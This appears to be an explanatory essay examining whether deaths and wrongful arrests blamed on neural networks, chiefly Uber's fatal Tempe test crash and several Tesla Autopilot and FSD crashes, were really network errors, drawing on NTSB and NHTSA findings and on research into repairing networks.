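# Deaths and wrongful arrests caused by neural network errors, and the research they motivated

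## What counts as a bug in a neural network?

A deep neural network is a function with many layers whose numerical weights come from training on examples, not from a programmer. These networks label photographs, translate text, compare faces and detect objects around a moving car. Reporters and investigators have linked some of the networks' mistakes to deaths and the arrest of innocent people.

Research papers on the safety of neural networks often begin from these cases. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, wrote that mistakes made by such networks "have led to loss of life" and to wrongful arrests, and that this had spurred work on understanding, verifying and testing them. Their own paper adds a method for repairing a network once someone has found a mistake. In support of the claim about harm they cite four news reports:

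- Joshua Brown died in Florida in May 2016 when his Tesla hit a lorry, and US regulators began to examine the car's Autopilot feature, according to the BBC's *US opens investigation into Tesla after fatal crash*.
- A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the subject of NPR's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).
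- Facebook's translation software turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to an arrest that Alex Hern reported in the Guardian in 2017.
- Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a face recognition error, the case behind Kashmir Hill's New York Times article of 2020, "Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm".

The sentence in the paper gives these citations but no detail. Whether it is true depends a lot on which mistakes count as the network's rather than those of the people who built it, bought it or acted on its output.

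### How a network arrives at an answer

A photograph enters a network as a list of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each node in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and so on to the last layer, whose numbers are the output. In a classifier, each output number stands for one category, and the category with the largest number is the answer.

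Sotoudeh and Thakur give an example of a network with one input, one output and three nodes in between. For inputs between 0 and 2, only two of the nodes, here called A and B, affect the output. Node A passes on the input *x* unchanged. Node B passes on *x* − 1, or zero if that is negative. The output is B minus A, so an input of 0.5 gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and an input of 1.5 gives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. Changing a single weight so that node B computes 2*x* − 1 instead of *x* − 1 raises the output for 1.5 from −1 to 0.5 but leaves the output for 0.5 unchanged. The arithmetic alone does not determine whether any of these outputs is right or wrong.

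Real networks are too large for anyone to choose the weights by hand, so training sets them. SqueezeNet, an image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur use in their experiments, has 18 layers and 727,626 adjustable numbers. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (Islam, Pan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the developer supplies examples and their expected outputs, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the expected ones. The training program then adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce that distance. Nobody writes down what a squirrel looks like. The finished weights fit the examples and, if the examples were plentiful and varied enough, also fit similar pictures.

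A network produces an answer for every input of the right size, because its multiplications and additions work on any numbers. Sotoudeh and Thakur cut SqueezeNet down to nine categories for one experiment, so it would have assigned one of those nine even to a photograph of something else. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs in the nine categories, but 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection of images that such networks commonly get wrong. A high confidence figure offers little protection against such errors, because it comes from the same weights as the label and is not an independent check. Their paper includes a photograph of a fox squirrel that SqueezeNet labels a sea lion with 99% confidence.

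Engineers can set a rule for how software acts on a network's score. Suppose a network scores each frame from a car's camera between 0 and 1 for the presence of a pedestrian. Four frames show a pedestrian and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.35. Six frames show an empty road and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. The rest of the software needs a yes or a no, so the engineers pick a threshold, the lowest score at which the software reports a pedestrian. A false positive is a report of a pedestrian who is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report one who is.

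| Threshold | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |

All three rows use the same network. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because one frame of an empty road scores 0.70, higher than two of the frames with a person in them. The weights don't determine whether needless braking or a missed pedestrian is worse, so somebody has to decide.

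Whether the network in this example is acceptable depends on the specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. If the specification is "Every frame with a pedestrian must score at least 0.5", the network fails because one such frame scored 0.35. If it is "At a threshold of 0.5, at least 80% of frames must be classified correctly", the same network passes because it classifies exactly eight of the ten frames correctly.

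### Three meanings of the word

Software engineers usually use "bug" to mean a mistake in code, and programs that build and train neural networks contain many. Islam and colleagues started with 415 bugs discussed on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 555 from projects on GitHub, where developers share code. They found usable fixes for 320 of the Stack Overflow bugs and 347 of the GitHub bugs. The most common fix on Stack Overflow, at 18.8%, was to change the shape of the data. One developer had stored an image as 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, but the network required the colour values before the pixel dimensions and an extra dimension in front of both.

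A mismatch of that sort tends to stop the program, and the developer notices. Other bugs let the program keep running. One fix in the collection reverses the order of the colour channels, from red-green-blue to blue-green-red. Without it, the network would receive pictures with red and blue swapped and still return labels for them. A mistake in the code can therefore show up only as a higher rate of wrong answers, which makes it hard to tell from the errors that any network makes. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) also identifies the training data and the software framework underneath the program as sources of bugs.

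A neural network can give a wrong output even when every line of its code is as the programmer intended, its data is in order and its training is complete. It may still classify a fox squirrel as a sea lion, with no faulty line of code to correct. Sotoudeh and Thakur use "buggy" in this sense when they call SqueezeNet a buggy network.

People also speak of a bug when the larger system around a network makes a wrong decision, whatever the network's output was. A car's perception system, which detects, classifies and tracks objects, passes its results to other software that plans and brakes. Federal investigators found that the design of Uber's system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, NPR reported. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed that design omission. When the output goes to a person, that person is also part of the system. *Wrongfully Arrested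 Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, by the American civil liberties organisation the ACLU, says the software "told the cops" that Williams was the thief. But software that compares photographs can only report a resemblance, and the police treated that resemblance as grounds for an arrest.

### Can a trained network contain a fault?

Some researchers who repair neural networks have doubted whether a network that misbehaves has a "fault" in it. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), who presented a repair tool called Arachne in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, observed that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it.

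Their own experiments show how much misbehaviour a developer has to expect. A fully trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, labelled all its training pictures correctly but got about 28% of unseen pictures wrong. Nobody had made a mistake; fitting the training examples perfectly does not ensure that a network will recognise the same kinds of object in new pictures.

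Sohn and colleagues had no catalogue of known faults to test their tool on, so they created some by stopping training early, which kept accuracy below 90%. They counted each type of confusion as a single fault, such as the 818 shirts that an under-trained network misclassified as T-shirts. A fault in this sense is a pattern in the outputs. But *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* quotes the engineering profession's standard glossary, which defines a software fault as a static defect, present in the program whether or not anyone runs it. It is hard to identify a defective weight that causes the network to label shirts as T-shirts, because thousands of weights contribute to every output and each also contributes to correct classifications. Sohn and colleagues left the question open and kept the word "fault" for convenience.

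Most later work on locating faults does not treat every misclassification as a bug. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls misclassifications "failure cases" and holds that they need not imply a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. The 2024 paper takes the same position.

In March 2019, before Arachne was published, a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered a good answer. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) adopted the programmer's view that a bug is any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. This definition lets us identify a bug without tracing it to a particular weight or a person's carelessness. We need only a statement of what the network should do and an input on which it does something else.

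The definition works very well for some networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur discuss one that advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft approaches. Its input is five numbers describing the situation, and its output is one of five pieces of advice. An engineer can write the rule "never turn towards an aircraft closer than a given distance" as a few inequalities. The rule applies to every input, so any input for which the network breaks it reveals a bug, even if no aircraft has ever been in that position and the network is right 99% of the time.

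This definition is harder to apply to camera images and faces because, as Kohli and colleagues acknowledge, correct behaviour is often difficult to specify precisely. Nobody can say, in terms of pixel values, what all pictures of a person crossing a road at night have in common, which is largely why networks are trained for the task. Researchers have therefore often used substitutes that they can write down, such as the requirement that a tiny change to a picture must not change its label. Kohli and colleagues show a picture of a sloth that a network labels correctly with over 99% confidence, and a copy, altered by at most 0.0078 in each pixel, that it labels a race car with the same confidence. An input altered slightly on purpose to produce an error, like this one, is called an adversarial example. The requirement rules out this error, but it does not require the original label to be right,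 so a network that consistently labelled sloths as race cars would satisfy it.

The doubt is partly fair, but it has more to do with the lack of a specification than with anything peculiar to networks. It seems best to call a wrong output an error, and to call it a bug in the trained network only when someone can name the specification it violates. Using the word "bug" does not establish who or what was responsible for the harm in any of the four incidents.

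### What to ask about each incident

To attribute a death or wrongful arrest to a neural network error, one must determine separately whether a neural network was in use, whether its output was wrong, and whether the wrong output contributed to the harm, as well as what else contributed.

The news reports often leave unclear whether a neural network was involved at all. Neither the BBC's report on the Tesla crash nor NPR's on the Uber crash contains the words "neural network". For the Facebook arrest, the evidence is circumstantial. International Business Times' *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* noted that Facebook had announced its move to neural translation in August 2017, two months before the story broke. Before that, Facebook had used a statistical method that matched phrases. A neural network therefore probably produced the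 translation, though an announcement about the whole site does not prove which system handled one post.

Deciding whether an output was wrong requires a record of the output and agreement on what it should have been. In its early account, Tesla said that the car had been unable to recognise the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. The BBC also reported the regulator's warning that opening an inquiry implied neither the presence nor the absence of a defect. The Uber case is better documented but harder to judge. The system identified Herzberg as a bicycle 1.2 seconds before the impact, and she was walking with a bicycle, so the label was not plainly false. NPR also reported that the system failed to predict her path. That was clearly an error, but predicting a path is a separate task from naming an object and need not involve the same network, or any network.

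A useful test of whether an error contributed to the harm is to imagine the output corrected and everything else unchanged. The error was one cause if the correction would have prevented the harm, and not otherwise. If it was a cause, the same test has to be applied to everything else that might have prevented the harm. The Uber crash involved many other failures. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* names lapses by the operator in the car, lax corporate governance and limited public oversight alongside the technical failures. There is less to test in the Facebook arrest. *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quoted the Israeli newspaper Haaretz as saying that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the Facebook post before the arrest. A correct translation would have given the police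 nothing to act on, and an officer who read Arabic would have seen that the translation was wrong.

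## Why did Uber's test car hit Elaine Herzberg?

A Volvo XC90 travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was using the car to test an automated driving system, software that performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it and take over in an emergency.

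The fullest account of the crash is the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. Uber gave the investigators the car's recorded data, so they could list the software's output at each moment before the impact.

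The road was dry, the street lights were on and none of the car's sensors reported a fault. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) away. Herzberg crossed from a wide median where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath, although signs there told pedestrians not to cross.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 m) away. From then on the system tracked her continuously but kept changing its label for her. "Other" in the table means an unknown object.

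| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other in turn (lidar) | Left lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane, beside the car |
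| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; alert sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Operator takes the steering wheel |

NPR reported that the software labeled Herzberg a bicycle 1.2 seconds before impact, but it had first applied that label at 2.6 seconds and dropped it in between.

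The car slowed from about 45 mph to 39 mph before it hit her because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not as an emergency response. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown that the system planned 0.2 seconds before impact had started before the operator took the wheel.

### Why the software did not predict that she would cross

Uber's software detected an object, estimated its speed and heading, and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and a goal typical of its label. The usual goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. If the predicted path crossed the test car's path, the software changed the car's speed or steering.

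Uber's software stopped using an object's tracking history as soon as the object's label changed, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical study that preceded the final report. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software generally predicted that a relabelled object would stay where it was. At 4.2 seconds before impact, it relabelled Herzberg as a "vehicle" and predicted that she would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for the software to predict movement, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The label then switched back and forth for about a second, and at every switch the software lost the evidence that she was moving steadily to the right, towards the car's lane.

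The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other." It treated them as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already partly in the Volvo's lane, the software planned to pass her on the right, the direction in which she was walking.

A correct label might not have been enough for the software to predict Herzberg's path. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from their measured speed if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously. The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalkers, although Uber's staff knew about the hazard. The company trained its operators to watch for people crossing between junctions, and its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

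### Why the car did not brake

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already in the car's path. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or jerk, the rate of change of deceleration, of more than 5 m/s³. Limiting jerk keeps the car from braking too suddenly.

In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software gave no alert. If the hazard remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

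Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Action suppression meant fewer false alarms but a slower response to real people, which is the same trade-off as choosing a threshold for a pedestrian detector. Uber relied on the operator to make up for the delay.

Some arithmetic shows how much time the wrong predictions wasted. At 3.9 seconds the car was 243 feet (74 m) from the point of impact and travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 m/s. Suppose that the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly at that moment and braked within its own limits:

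1. Deceleration rises by 5 m/s² every second, so it reaches 7 m/s² after 1.4 seconds.
2. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and is still moving at 15.1 m/s. It covers 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.7 m.
3. At a steady 7 m/s² it needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.3 m to stop.

The car would have stopped after a total of 42 m, with 32 m to spare. Covering those 32 m at 20 m/s takes 1.6 seconds, so the software could have started braking as late as about 2.3 seconds before the impact, ignoring any delay in the computer or the brakes. Even a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds, when the "bicycle" label first appeared, would have been just early enough. At 3.9 seconds, the car could have stopped with much gentler braking than the limits allowed, and action suppression would never have been triggered.

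By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 22 m from Herzberg, judging by its recorded speeds, and could not stop in time within the software's limits. If it had skipped action suppression and braked at once, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit made braking force build up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph. Designing the software not to brake just to soften a crash reduced Herzberg's chance of survival, but the software's late recognition of the danger reduced it more.

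### The safeguards around the software

Volvo sells the XC90 with automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched off Volvo's braking system whenever it took control of the car. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

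Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, varying how Herzberg might have walked across 20 runs. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping completely because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have done. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

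The operator was the other safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators note unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

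Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to record the system's mistakes. Uber gave that task to the driver after it installed the tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The driver no longer had a colleague who could also watch the road, and whose presence might have discouraged watching television.

Uber's managers had reason to expect operators to use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They still rarely checked the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that they had ever checked this operator's videos, though she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

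### What the Board concluded

NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator. It names her failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system" because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then lists three contributing failures by Uber:

- "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures"
- "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators"
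- a "lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency"

Automation complacency is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

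NTSB left the wrong labels and wrong path predictions out of this statement and dealt with them separately, as limitations whose risk Uber had failed to manage. It reasoned that engineers should expect an experimental system to make mistakes, so the danger to the public depends on the safeguards around it. That is sensible advice for a company testing cars, but the software's errors were still a cause of the death.

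The operator's place at the top of the list is also hard to reconcile with the rest of NTSB's analysis. NTSB reviewed research on people who monitor automated systems and concluded that humans are very poor at the task, and worse when failures are rare. Uber gave one person this job for hours at a time and rarely checked whether she was doing it. She broke a clear rule, and most of the blame for the final six seconds may well be hers, but the design was still weak because it depended on her never breaking that rule.

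### Recommendations, repairs and the criminal case

The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require developers to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Submission was voluntary at the time, and the regulator published no evaluations. The NTSB asked Arizona to require developers to apply for a permit with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before issuing the permit. It also asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Its only recommendation to Uber was to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the organisation.

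By the time of the final report, Uber had changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changed, and to be able to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it would only reduce the force of a crash. It had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

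Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system chimed if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018), a blog post about the safety document Uber had published that November, a safety researcher objected that the company still relied on road tests to find problems, though he added that many other developers did the same.

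Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own simulation of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road.

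Prosecutors decided in March 2019 not to bring criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Was it a neural network's error?

The available documents do not show whether a neural network produced the wrong labels. Neither NTSB document mentions neural networks, and the final report mentions machine learning only in a general remark about how developers build such systems.

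Twelve days before the crash, Ranney (2018), an engineer in Uber's self-driving division, presented the software as a sequence of perception, prediction, planning and control in *Inside a Self-Driving Uber*. His diagram of Uber's release process includes a step called "Update ML Models" (ML stands for machine learning). Trained models were therefore part of the development process, but his slides do not identify which components used them or whether they were neural networks.

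Two research papers that Uber's engineers released five and six months after the crash are more specific about prediction, though neither shows what was running in the car that hit Herzberg. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (2018) describes a method for predicting the movements of other road users, which the engineers reported testing on self-driving vehicles. For *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), they collected 240 hours of driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, which borders Tempe, and trained deep networks to predict vehicles' paths six seconds ahead. They tracked the vehicles with a Kalman filter, which combines a series of noisy measurements into an estimate of position and speed.

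A neural network probably helped label objects in the car, since this was a common approach by 2018. But the crash was not simply a case of a network misreading a photograph. Investigators attributed the first wrong label to radar and the later ones to lidar, although the system classified objects by combining data from both with camera images. In the recordings they examined from the two forward-facing cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. The rule that discarded her tracking history also looks like an engineering decision, which more training would not have corrected.

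The label "vehicle" was wrong, "other" failed to identify her, and "bicycle" was partly right. All the predicted paths were wrong, because none had her walking across the road. Recognizing these errors is easier than specifying in advance what the perception system should have done. More than a year after the crash, in *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*, Uber's director of product safety engineering still listed "identifying AI Requirements" among the industry's challenges (Kenner, 2019). A requirement about motion would have been simpler to state: changing an object's label must not erase the record of where it has been.

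The wrong labels may have contributed to Herzberg's death. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian from 5.2 seconds before impact, with everything else unchanged, it would have kept her tracking history and could have predicted from her speed that she would cross, in time to stop. It might still have failed, because its design made no allowance for jaywalkers. If the software had kept her tracking history despite the wrong labels, it would have had several seconds of evidence that something was moving across the road at walking pace, and might have braked without ever identifying her. Uber's simulation cannot show whether correct labels or a preserved tracking history would have been enough to prevent the crash, because the new version of the software included both corrections and others.

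The labelling errors were probably one cause of Herzberg's death, along with the rule about tracking history, the Volvo's disabled automatic braking and the operator's phone use. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the case fairly if "mistake" means an error by the car's perception system. It is reasonable to guess that a deep neural network made the mistake, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

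## What part did perception errors play in deaths in cars with driver assistance?

Joshua Brown was using Autopilot when his Tesla Model S ran under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, on the afternoon of 7 May 2016. The truck was turning left across his side of the highway. The trailer sheared off the car's roof, and Brown died. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, so it steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Brown was a customer using a feature already on sale, unlike the employee Uber paid to supervise its experimental software.

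Tesla's account, that a white trailer went undetected against a bright sky, describes a perception error, but federal investigators explained the crash differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that it had found no defect in Autopilot or the car's automatic emergency braking, and no case in which they had failed to perform as designed. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods.

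### How a system can miss a truck and still work as designed

Tesla's emergency braking used a camera and a radar, and it braked only if both detected a threat. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was crossing. A Mobileye chip classified the camera's images using a large set of pictures of the backs of vehicles. According to NHTSA, the side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target in that set. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

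Other carmakers had accepted the same limit. A research project that finished in 2011 had tested automatic braking for crossing vehicles and found that the systems usually recognised them very late or not at all. The researchers also worried that braking for crossing traffic would cause more false alarms. When NHTSA later asked a dozen manufacturers, none had designed a car up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path.

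Tesla described what the car failed to detect, while NHTSA compared the car's behaviour with what its makers had designed it to do. If a bug is behaviour that violates the specification, the emergency braking had no bug, because its specification left out crossing trucks. That doesn't make the specification a good one, since crossing trucks are common on highways with junctions. Autopilot would run on such highways, although the owner's manual told drivers to use its steering only on highways and limited-access roads.

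Correcting the camera's output alone would probably not have saved Brown, because the car would still have needed matching output from the radar. An attentive driver probably could have avoided the crash. NHTSA estimated that the truck was visible for at least seven seconds, and at 74 mph (33 m/s) the car covered about 230 m in seven seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would have stopped in about 130 m.

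NHTSA called distraction lasting more than seven seconds uncommon but foreseeable. It accepted that Tesla had considered such misuse and had addressed the unreasonable risk it posed. A second NHTSA team later reported that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of Brown's trip and had shown 13 alerts about his hands, to which he responded after an average of 16 seconds. The alerts got his hands back on the wheel for a while, but the car could not directly detect whether he was looking at the road.

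### The same crash three years later

Jeremy Banner, 50, died in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, when his Tesla Model 3 drove under the trailer of a truck that was crossing a highway before dawn. The truck had slowed at a stop sign but had not stopped. Banner had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash, and the car hit the trailer at 69 mph without braking or swerving. These details come from the NTSB's January 2020 brief, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

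Tesla had replaced much of the technology between the two cars:

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Cameras for driver assistance | One, facing forward | Several, including three facing forward |
| Image software | Mobileye's | Tesla's own |
| Condition for emergency braking | Camera and radar agree | Camera and radar agree |
| Braking for crossing traffic | Outside the design | Outside the design |

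Tesla announced in October 2016 that its new cars would process images with its own neural network, so a network very probably processed the camera images in the Delray Beach crash. Tesla told investigators that this vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck" as an object or threat, which is a clearer admission of a perception error than anything in the Williston findings. The camera's detections never matched the radar's.

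The truck moved into the highway about four seconds before the impact, after another car had passed in front of it. The Tesla was then roughly 123 m away, travelling at 69 mph. It needed about 68 m to stop if it decelerated at 7 m/s², so braking had to start within about 1.8 seconds. Software that recognised the truck promptly and braked for it could have stopped the car in time. Recognising the truck would not have been enough on its own, because Tesla had not designed its emergency braking or collision warnings to respond to crossing traffic.

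Banner's hands applied no detectable force to the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. He received no alert because, at the speed he was traveling, Autopilot showed its first hands-off alert only after about 25 seconds, enough time to travel almost half a mile.

The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check such restrictions. Tesla's manual described Autopilot as designed for roads without cross traffic, but this road had 34 junctions and private driveways within five miles. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had asked six manufacturers to limit where their systems would run, and only Tesla gave no official reply. Tesla argued elsewhere that drivers decide where to use driver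 assistance and can use Autopilot safely on undivided roads if they stay attentive.

Of the three Tesla deaths, Walter Huang's is the most likely to have resulted from a perception error. In both Florida crashes the software failed to act, but near Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, Autopilot steered Huang's Model X out of its lane and towards a concrete barrier. The car sped up to 71 mph in the final three seconds because it was no longer following another vehicle. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it and his probable distraction by a game on his phone. Another driver later filmed Autopilot following the wrong white line at the same place, so it is plausible that the software also misread the lane markings in Huang's crash. If it did, reading them correctly would have kept the car out of the barrier even with the driver looking away.

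### From the Autopilot recall to Full Self-Driving

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those with Autopilot in the United States. NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. The recall's software update added more alerts and checks on drivers' attention but did not repair the cars' vision.

NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and kept 467 for analysis. In 211 of those 467, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. A car that drives into a visible obstacle has either failed to detect it or failed to respond, so perception errors probably caused some of the 211 crashes, but the published categories do not separate those crashes from the rest. When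 NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update had worked.

NHTSA has since examined perception more directly, in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which handles city streets as well as highways but still requires a driver to supervise it. The agency opened an investigation in October 2024 after a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian (CarComplaints.com, *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall (Reuters, *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes*, 2026).

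Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when glare, dust or fog degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, that raise doubts about this safeguard. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software warned the driver only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

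In these crashes, the perception system missed a vehicle, and the software that should have recognised the poor visibility either failed to do so or warned the driver too late. Correcting either error might have prevented a crash, though a warning helps only if the driver has time to react. Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the government. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

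NHTSA has not yet established a defect. In July 2026 it asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using only cameras. The title alone doesn't show that radar would have prevented any of these crashes.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after reports that cars ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD on. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reported that the investigation covered 2.9 million vehicles and that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December. A car may run a red light because it fails to detect the light or because it detects the light and then makes a bad decision, and the complaints alone are not enough to determine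 which happened.

### The Benavides verdict

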